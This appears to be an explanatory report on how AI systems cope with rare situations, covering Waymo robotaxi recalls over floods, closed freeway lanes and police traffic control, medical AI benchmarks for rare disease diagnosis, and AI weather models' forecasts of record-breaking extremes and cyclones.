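On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over this behaviour in May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the failure was in how the car responded to the water, training the system to recognise floodwater better would not have been enough alone.

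As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its cars' maps and added weather-related restrictions to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such limits can take effect within hours, and Waymo applied them on the day of the incident. They prevent harm only if the company can predict where the hazard will appear, and they reduce service in bad weather.

In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy, and it is unclear whether the company has completed one. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the Bay Area. One Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it then suspended the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The May recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the November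 failures may have had a different cause.

Driverless cars have had trouble with freeway roadworks more than once. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a car that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

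California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, with no permanent remedy yet for the problem with closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. The published comparison covers only ordinary streets, so even a serious collision in a closed freeway lane would not have changed it.

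A second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). The case resembles Koopman's example of the worker with a stop sign, because the right action depends on a person's role and on what that person signalled a moment earlier.

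### Why a low crash rate can hide recurring failures

The two records measure different things. Most of the crashes in the human benchmark come from common conflicts, such as two cars meeting at an intersection, and many involve speeding, alcohol or distraction. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit and doesn't get distracted can avoid a large share of these crashes without being good at handling unusual situations.

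The rare failures are too few, and too seldom harmful, to change the overall safety record much. Austin and Atlanta together documented about 30 illegal passes of school buses. Suppose, for illustration, that one such pass in 1,000 seriously injures a child. The 30 passes would add 0.03 expected serious injuries, compared with about 55 serious crashes avoided. Even if the risk were one in ten, they would add only 3. The fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average but still worse than a careful driver around school buses.

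Waymo argues that its low crash rate is evidence that its cars can handle difficult situations, because events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car happen regularly at its scale. The argument is sound for events common enough to affect the crash rate. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries (NHTSA). Waymo had 7 injury crashes in that category of collision, compared with an expected 93. No comparable figure exists for floods, closed lanes or officers directing traffic.

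A list of failures shows which failures happen, but it cannot give a failure rate without a count of how often cars met the same situation and handled it well. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises one such list, from a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including cars that obstructed emergency crews and one whose passenger escaped from floodwater through a window. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

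Rare failures also spread differently in a robotaxi fleet because the cars share software. A person who misunderstands the rule about school buses is only one driver, but when Waymo's August release introduced the same error, it affected about 3,000 cars within weeks. A successful update likewise corrects every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

### Does a bigger fleet help?

Waymo's mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026, and Claims Journal has reported plans to expand the fleet to 20,000 cars. Koopman expects growth to bring more trouble because more cars, miles and cities mean more encounters with edge cases. But a larger fleet also collects examples of those cases sooner. The net effect depends mainly on how long fixes take and whether they work.

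In a hypothetical example, the software mishandles a certain situation once every million miles, and engineers need eight weeks to correct it, as long as Waymo took from the first known school-bus event to the last updated car. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would fail 16 times before the correction was complete, and a fleet driving 20 million would fail 160 times. The problem would appear sooner in the larger fleet, but engineers would have to correct it ten times faster to keep the number of failures at 16.

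A large fleet has a clearer advantage for much rarer situations. The smaller fleet would encounter a once-in-100-million-miles event about once a year, too seldom to tell a reproducible failure from a one-off. The larger fleet would encounter it about ten times a year, enough to compare cases and check whether an update had helped. The benefit depends on Waymo noticing the events, which is harder when nobody crashes. Its own monitoring found the first known case of the school-bus fault, but video in the news prompted the federal investigation.

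Experience from past driving is less useful when a fleet expands into places with different conditions. Waymo's figures come from cities with almost no snow, so even another hundred million miles there would provide little information about driving in a blizzard. A large fleet can also have problems that would barely matter in a small one, as when a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars stuck at once.

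The school-bus and construction-zone cases suggest that finding rare failures is no longer the main difficulty for Waymo. The company had already issued recalls for both problems when later incidents occurred. Restricting the cars can keep people safe in the meantime, but it also reduces what Waymo can learn from them. While the cars stay off freeways, they gain no driverless experience of closed freeway lanes, so the company has to test any fix in other ways before they return.

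## Can medical AI recognise rare diseases and atypical presentations?

A doctor who misses a rare disease may never find out, because the patient often moves on to another clinic, whereas a robotaxi company usually hears within days or weeks that its car mishandled an encounter with a school bus. But medicine has one advantage over driving, because researchers have named thousands of rare diseases and catalogued their usual signs, while nobody has a list of every strange thing that can happen on a road. An AI system can therefore look up a disease that its training data barely cover, if someone has described it.

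A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, report that there are more than 10,000 such diseases and that between 3.5% and 8% of people have one. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would expect 70 to 160 of them to have a rare disease, but would have, on average, fewer than one patient with any particular rare disease.

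Patients with a rare disease wait an average of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis, according to *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Much of the delay comes before anyone suspects a rare disease. The early signs often resemble those of a common illness, so the doctor has no reason to order the tests that would reveal the rare one.

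### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

Testing everyone might seem to solve this. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a test for it has 99% sensitivity (it detects 99% of people with the disease) and 99% specificity (it clears 99% of people without it). Of a million people, 100 have the disease and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. So

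chance that a positive result is right = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

The specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the positive results to be right. Positive results are also more reliable when a doctor already suspects the disease. If a patient's symptoms raise the chance of the disease to 1 in 10, a positive result from the original test is right 92% of the time.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI screening tool that estimates at a patient's first visit whether they have any rare disease. It detected 77.8% of the rare cases and cleared 93.5% of the others, and 82% of its alarms were correct. But about 27% of the cases in the dataset were rare diseases, far more than in an ordinary clinic. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 39% of alarms would be correct if 5% of patients had a rare disease, and 11% if only 1% did. Such alarms could still be useful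 if they lead to a second look at the patient's records, but much less so if they lead to an invasive test. The same arithmetic applies to the system described in *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to search a hospital's entire record system for patients with unrecognised rare diseases.

Most studies test AI only on patients who turned out to have a rare disease. The results show how well a system can name the disease, but not whether it would have flagged these patients in a crowded waiting room.

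### DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) introduced DeepRare, the best-known of these systems. In DeepRare, a general language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, directs specialised programs with access to more than 40 tools and sources. The system first converts a doctor's notes into phenotype terms, the standard names for signs and symptoms. It then searches the medical literature and a bank of earlier cases for matches, and runs older diagnostic software on the terms. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, it also ranks the genetic variants most likely to cause disease. The language model then drafts a list of diagnoses, looks up each disease and checks it against the patient. If none fits, the system searches again.

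With phenotype terms alone, DeepRare's first suggestion was right in an average of 57.18% of cases (Recall@1). The next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, reached 33.39%. Most of DeepRare's advantage comes from its tools and checking. On five public datasets, DeepSeek-V3 scored 27% by itself and 57% as part of DeepRare, and replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o made little difference. Looking things up also helps because researchers discover more than 250 rare genetic diseases a year, so a model relying only on its training would soon be out of date.

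For 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, adding gene sequences raised DeepRare's Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1%. Exomiser, an older program that compares a patient's features and genetic variants with databases of known diseases, reached 55.9%. At a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare reached 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so these gaps measure what the rest of the system adds.

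Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 64.4% of 163 cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. The physicians could search the internet but not use AI. They had only the phenotype terms for each case, not the original notes, and could not examine or question the patient, so the comparison measures one part of a specialist's job.

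Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's first five suggestions. In 41% of them, DeepRare gave too much weight to vague findings and too little to informative ones. In another 38.5%, it named a disease that looks almost the same as the right one and can't be distinguished from it by phenotype terms alone. Only 2.5% of the failures came from factual errors in its reasoning. More training examples would do little to prevent the lookalike errors, because telling those diseases apart requires a further test on the patient.

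### RaDaR

Chen and colleagues' model, RaDaR, reads a doctor's notes directly instead of converting them into phenotype terms. It has 32 billion parameters, few enough for a hospital to run it on its own computers. They trained it on about 49,000 published case reports and about twice as many synthetic ones. Its main accuracy measure is Recall@5, the share of cases in which the right disease is among its first five suggestions. A high score is easier to get on this measure than on DeepRare's Recall@1, which counts only the first suggestion.

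RaDaR's Recall@5 was 42.5% on nearly 13,000 published cases cut off before any diagnostic tests, compared with 38.4% for the next best open model. Its lead was 1.07 percentage points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and 6.90 points for those that affect about one in a million. Specialised training therefore seems to help most where ordinary medical text is scarcest. When the cases included decisive test results, RaDaR's accuracy rose to 70.3%, but it no longer led in every prevalence group.

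Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR could shorten the search for a diagnosis, using the hospital records of 113 patients whose rare diseases doctors had eventually identified. For each visit, the model received everything recorded up to that point and listed up to ten possible diseases. It named the right one before the doctors first suspected it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested the right group of disorders at the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth, and a genetic test on the affected tissue later supported it.

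The model's average lead was 1.87 months, a small part of the 46 months that typically passed between a patient's first symptoms and a doctor's suspicion. About 40 of those months came before the patient reached the hospital, and the study had no records from that period. The comparison also favoured the model, which could list ten diseases at every visit without penalty for wrong ones. A doctor who followed up every suggestion would have ordered many unnecessary tests.

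The randomised trial provides stronger evidence, because it measured what doctors did with RaDaR's suggestions. Of the 84 physicians who enrolled, 76 finished. Each diagnosed five real cases of rare disease alone, then tried again with either internet search or internet search plus RaDaR. Both groups got 11–13% right alone. On the second attempt, the search-only group got 28.00% right and the RaDaR group got 49.44%, a difference of 21.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). Both groups spent just under four minutes on each case. The control group was not allowed to use any language model, so the trial does not show whether RaDaR is better than a general chatbot.

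RaDaR also made physicians more confident when they were wrong. They reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the control group, which used search alone. Physicians using RaDaR made fewer errors overall, but based on the error rates, about 33% of all their diagnoses were both wrong and confident, compared with about 20% in the control group. Doctors are least likely to recheck this kind of error.

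### Why other studies find much lower accuracy

Several studies have found that language models do poorly on rare diseases. For *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted phenotype terms from the discharge notes of 145 patients in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of records from a Boston hospital. They tested five open models, and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, listed the right disease first only about 20% of the time.

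*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the cases of 90 patients from a US programme for people whose illness other doctors could not identify. The patients had been seeking a diagnosis for a median of 7.6 years. GPT-4o's list of suggestions included the exact diagnosis in 13.3% of cases.

Reese and colleagues compared language models with Exomiser, a traditional diagnostic tool, on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser, using phenotype terms and no genetic data, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, while the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Some members of the team had helped develop Exomiser.

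| Source | Cases | What the AI received | Best result for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Several collections, mostly public | Phenotype terms | 57.2% right first |
| Chen and colleagues | 211 patients at a Beijing hospital | Admission notes | 66.9% right in first five |
| Reese and colleagues | 5,213 published cases | Phenotype terms chosen by experts | 23.6% right first |
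| Eiz AlDin and colleagues | 145 hospital patients | About 128 extracted phenotype terms each | 20% right first |
| Shyr and colleagues | 90 patients with long-unsolved illnesses | Clinical summary | 13.3% right anywhere in list |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the systems were given to read. When Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on records from three Chinese hospitals, it scored 21 to 35 percentage points below RaDaR. DeepRare was at some disadvantage, because one of its diagnostic programs was offline and only part of its case bank was public. But RaDaR lost 29 to 44 points on the same patients when it received phenotype terms instead of full notes. The published percentages imply that RaDaR found the right disease for about 99 of the 273 patients from the terms alone, compared with about 98 for DeepRare. RaDaR's lead therefore seems to come mainly from reading the notes. The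 specialists in the DeepRare study probably lost accuracy for the same reason, since they too saw only the terms.

In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with another model, RareSeek-R1. Its first suggestion was right in 68.4% of cases with full records and 19.2% with phenotype terms alone. A list of terms leaves out how the illness developed, which treatments worked and who else in the family was ill.

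Input format also explains why Exomiser can look better or far worse than a language model. Reese and colleagues gave it terms that experts had selected and checked. Yang and colleagues used terms that software had extracted from hospital records, and Exomiser's first suggestion was right in only 5.7% of cases. Neither test included genetic data, with which Exomiser works best. With such data, it ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from a British genome project. A hospital with gene sequences and carefully chosen terms therefore has good reason to keep using it.

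The choice of cases matters about as much. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies and found an average Recall@1 of 43.3%. The average was 52.0% on the RareBench cases but only 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the set that Reese and colleagues used. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million made up about 29% of the diseases in RareBench and 53% of the Phenopacket Store diseases that could be matched to prevalence data, which were just under half of that set's diseases. Rarity is not the only factor, because models also did poorly on a third set that had about the same share of these very rare diseases as RareBench but only one patient for each disease.

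The Undiagnosed Diseases Network selects for difficulty in another way, by admitting only patients whom other doctors have failed to diagnose. In a set of its cases, GPT-4o diagnosed 12 patients correctly (13.3%), whereas the network's own clinical review had diagnosed 5 (5.6%). GPT-4o's accuracy was well below DeepRare's figures. GPT-4o took about five seconds and cost about three cents per case.

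Newer models do better, but input format has a larger effect. GPT-4o had a Recall@1 of 19.9% on a slightly smaller set of Phenopacket Store cases, about 4 points below o1-preview. In the *RareLens* tests, GPT-5's top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 57.1% of cases with information from the first visit and in 81.0% once laboratory and imaging results were included. These comparisons include no general model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current systems may well do better.

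Some of the high scores may also reflect memorisation. Many test cases come from published reports, and a language model's training data may have included those reports along with the diagnoses. Nguyen and colleagues judged this a serious risk for 18 of the 19 results they pooled. Unpublished hospital records, such as those Chen and colleagues used to test RaDaR, largely avoid the problem.

A model's accuracy can also depend on whether its training data included the disease, even if the patient is new. One specialised model in the review was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training set and in 7.0% when it had not. A system that looked up information was still right in only 13.8% of cases involving the diseases missing from that set. RaDaR's training data left out nearly 2,000 rare diseases because too little was known about their signs to generate synthetic cases.

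### When a common disease looks unusual

Atypical presentations of common diseases are a separate problem. Heart attacks, for example, are common but occur much less often without chest pain. Atypical presentations can still affect many patients. If a disease affects 1 person in 100 and 5% of them have an unusual form, that form affects 1 person in 2,000, which is the threshold for a rare disease.

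The base rate now works in favour of the right diagnosis. Suppose that 10% of the patients who arrive at an emergency department with breathlessness have a certain common disease. Its typical sign is present in 80% of them and in 20% of the other patients. For a patient without the sign,

chance of the disease = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 2.7%.

The missing sign makes the disease less likely but does not rule it out, and the disease is still about 270 times more likely than one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. A system will miss the one in five patients who have the disease without its typical sign if it treats that sign as essential, or if it suggests a rare disease whenever a presentation is unusual.

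The methods that help with rare diseases may help less with atypical presentations. A search for the disease will mostly return its textbook description, which the patient does not fit. Training data contain many cases of the disease, but most are typical. If doctors missed an atypical case, the record may carry the wrong diagnosis, and a model trained on it will learn their mistake. A model can also be accurate on the disease overall while missing its unusual form, as with the hidden subsets in medical imaging.

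Researchers could directly measure how much atypical presentations reduce a model's accuracy by taking typical cases and replacing the classic signs with ones that doctors know from atypical patients. Comparing a common disease with a rare one does not isolate this effect, because the disease and its signs change together. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, testing four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease of cartilage.

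The nearest evidence comes from unusual forms of rare diseases. Yang and colleagues grouped 4,306 patients by how many textbook features of their disease appeared in their records. More than half had at most one. RareSeek-R1 listed the correct diagnosis among its top five for 78.7% of these patients, only about 5 percentage points below the 84.0% for patients with more than four features. The full records contained other clues, such as scans and responses to treatment. However, the model had trained on records from the same institutions, and a record may contain few textbook features because the notes were brief rather than because the illness was unusual.

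In MIMIC-RD, the models saw only phenotype terms and failed disproportionately on patients whose features overlapped less with the documented picture. The two results are compatible if the rest of the record can make up for missing textbook signs. This would favour giving a system the full notes and test results for common diseases, but neither study tested common diseases.

Language models can do well on difficult cases. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared models with gastroenterologists on 67 hard cases with digestive symptoms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1% of the instructive diagnoses, compared with 45.5% for gastroenterologists using search engines and other traditional resources. The study had no matching set of typical cases, so it does not measure how much accuracy either side lost because a case was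 unusual.

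## Can AI weather models forecast extremes absent from their training data?

Most AI weather models learn from the same public archive, so researchers can remove the strongest storms, train a model on the rest and see what it predicts when such a storm forms. They can rarely choose which road scenes or patients an AI system has trained on.

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each cell, one short time step after another. An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from past weather instead of solving those equations. Its training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and then uses that prediction as input to forecast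 further ahead. Once trained, it runs at least 10,000 times faster than a conventional model, and it is often more accurate on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google's GraphCast beat HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

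### Training without the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI model on gray swans, meaning events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record. The team used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is cheap enough to retrain many times. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five versions of the 1979–2015 training data:

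| Version | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | All samples with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same number of samples, none of them containing a strong storm |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

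The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per version.

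One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph within 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random versions reached Category 5, about a day late. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. In all 255 of their forecasts, the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa limit, these networks predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then barely strengthen further. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken, although it was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

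The random version shows that the smaller amount of data was not the cause. The usual checks did not reveal a problem, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and cyclone paths.

### Transfer between oceans

Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data harmed forecasts much less than removing them from all oceans. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also forecast those storms far better than the version trained with no strong storms at all. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because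 the input implicitly encodes a storm's location, so the network could have learned separate behaviour for each ocean.

Training on other low-pressure storms was not enough for this transfer. The version without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Similarly, in the earlier result on artificial languages, networks reused rules they had learned but could not infer a rare rule from the common ones.

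In April 2024, rainfall in Dubai reached roughly twice the highest value for the region in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model predicted it up to eight days ahead. This may be a real case of transfer, as Messori and colleagues report that similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data probably made the forecasts possible. An event can therefore be unprecedented for a city without being out-of-distribution for a model trained on the whole globe.

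The experiment tested one model on one kind of hazard. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they say models may be able to learn some extremes, unlike cyclones, from weaker examples.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on real record-breaking events instead of removing data. They defined a record as a later value more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 in the same grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of them.

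Over the whole year, GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, while a third, Pangu-Weather, did not. All three were better than HRES on wind. On records alone, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They found the same pattern in 2018.

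Two replies in October 2026 challenged this conclusion. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. HRES runs one physical simulation, so its forecast may be any of those outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average would be 38°C. Among days with these odds, those that break the record average 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. For days above 42°C, it is 4.7°C too low. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore don't prove a cap, since even a perfect forecast of the average would show them.

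A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

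A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, which means many of its misses came from errors that forecasters can correct. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI models still did better on a score that also penalises false alarms. Both methods did worse when compared with weather station data, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast and 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble.

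In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. For forecasts made two days ahead, their scores on heat beyond the old record were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage grew to 55–62%. This larger advantage is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 cases were so extreme and some may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain also came from days when no such heat occurred, because the physics ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it happened. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 17.9% worse than the physics ensemble's. The evidence for cold was stronger, since all four AI ensembles also beat the physics ensemble on the extreme cases that did occur.

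The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's operational data. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets. However, this test still selected cases by their outcome.

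The case for a general cap on the temperatures AI models can forecast is now weak. But neither reply repeated the cyclone experiment with an ensemble, and a local heat record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

### Newer models still underestimate cyclone winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent AI ensembles on tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the ECMWF ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

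The training data may be part of the cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. The AI models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational data. Training on more years of ERA5 would repeat the error. The models' storms were otherwise plausible, because wind rose as pressure fell in nearly the same way as in the reference data.

Storm paths are easier to learn because they depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Unusual paths can still be hard to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

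### The cost of missing only the worst event

Emergency planners often have to act while a disaster is still unlikely. If protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth paying when the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C / L.

Suppose an evacuation costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million in losses if a Category 5 storm hit. Evacuating is then worthwhile if the probability of such a storm is above 5%. If 3 of 50 forecasts show a Category 5 storm, the estimated probability is 6% and the planner should evacuate. But if the model makes every storm slightly too weak, those three forecasts may show Category 4 instead, in which case the estimate drops to zero and the planner would decide not to evacuate.

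In one comparison that Messori and colleagues review, the physics-based model HRES detected more extremes, while ECMWF's AI model gave fewer false alarms. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the loss, as it often is when lives are at risk. The AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive.

Underestimating a storm also leads to the wrong preparations. The force of wind on a building grows with the square of the wind's speed, so a forecast that underestimates the speed by 20% underestimates the force by 36%. Planners using the removal experiment's forecasts of Hurricane Lee would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

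### What physics adds

More historical data can't quickly supply the missing extremes. FourCastNet was trained on 37 years of data, and an event that strikes a given place once in 1,000 years on average has about a 3.6% chance of appearing there in a record of that length. Physics-based models use equations that apply to both unprecedented and ordinary storms, but they still make errors, partly because they have to approximate processes smaller than their grid cells, such as the rising air inside thunderclouds.

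Adding a single physical rule to a neural network may not be enough. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the storm's and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and did so about as badly with the full data as without strong storms. Since the full version still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well, the broken balance does not explain why the other version failed.

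Hybrid systems combine AI with a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers, and in most of the hybrid studies among them, AI corrects or refines a physics-based model's output, often with large gains for extremes. In others, AI predicts the large-scale weather and a physics-based model calculates the local detail. For the North China floods of July 2023, this second approach extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead. *FAST-ML* (2026) uses machine learning only for the processes that a cyclone model's physics does not resolve, while the physical equations limit a storm's energy.

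Hybrids can also produce extremes that nobody has observed. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined a simplified physics-based climate model with an AI model trained on 100 years of its output:

1. The physics-based model starts 400 simulations of a summer.
2. At set times, the AI model predicts which of them are heading towards a heatwave.
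3. The algorithm copies the promising simulations, drops others and keeps track of the changes so that it can still calculate correct probabilities.
4. The physics-based model continues the simulations that remain.

The method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. For events that occur once in 10,000 years, it was more than 100 times as efficient by most measures, though only about 10 times by one measure for France. On its own, the AI model got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, despite running 50,000 simulations. It could identify which simulations were getting closer to a heatwave, but it could not correctly simulate rare heatwaves itself.

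Lancelin and colleagues checked these frequencies against a much longer run of the same climate model, so the test does not show how well that model represents real heatwaves. Hybrid models, which combine physical equations with learned components, can also have problems outside familiar conditions. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) tested one such model, NeuralGCM, in a world 3°C or 4°C warmer. Its changes in average temperature and rainfall resembled those of physics-based climate models, but its upper atmosphere warmed differently.

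## Does large-scale pretraining make methods for imbalanced data obsolete?

Researchers in image recognition have no equations for identifying a rare bird or tumour, whereas weather forecasters can use physical equations when their data contain no similar storm. They have therefore tried to learn more from the few rare examples they have. Their field, long-tailed recognition, is older than today's foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. These models recognise many of the classes that the field struggled with, but developers who train them further on imbalanced data still have to correct for the imbalance.

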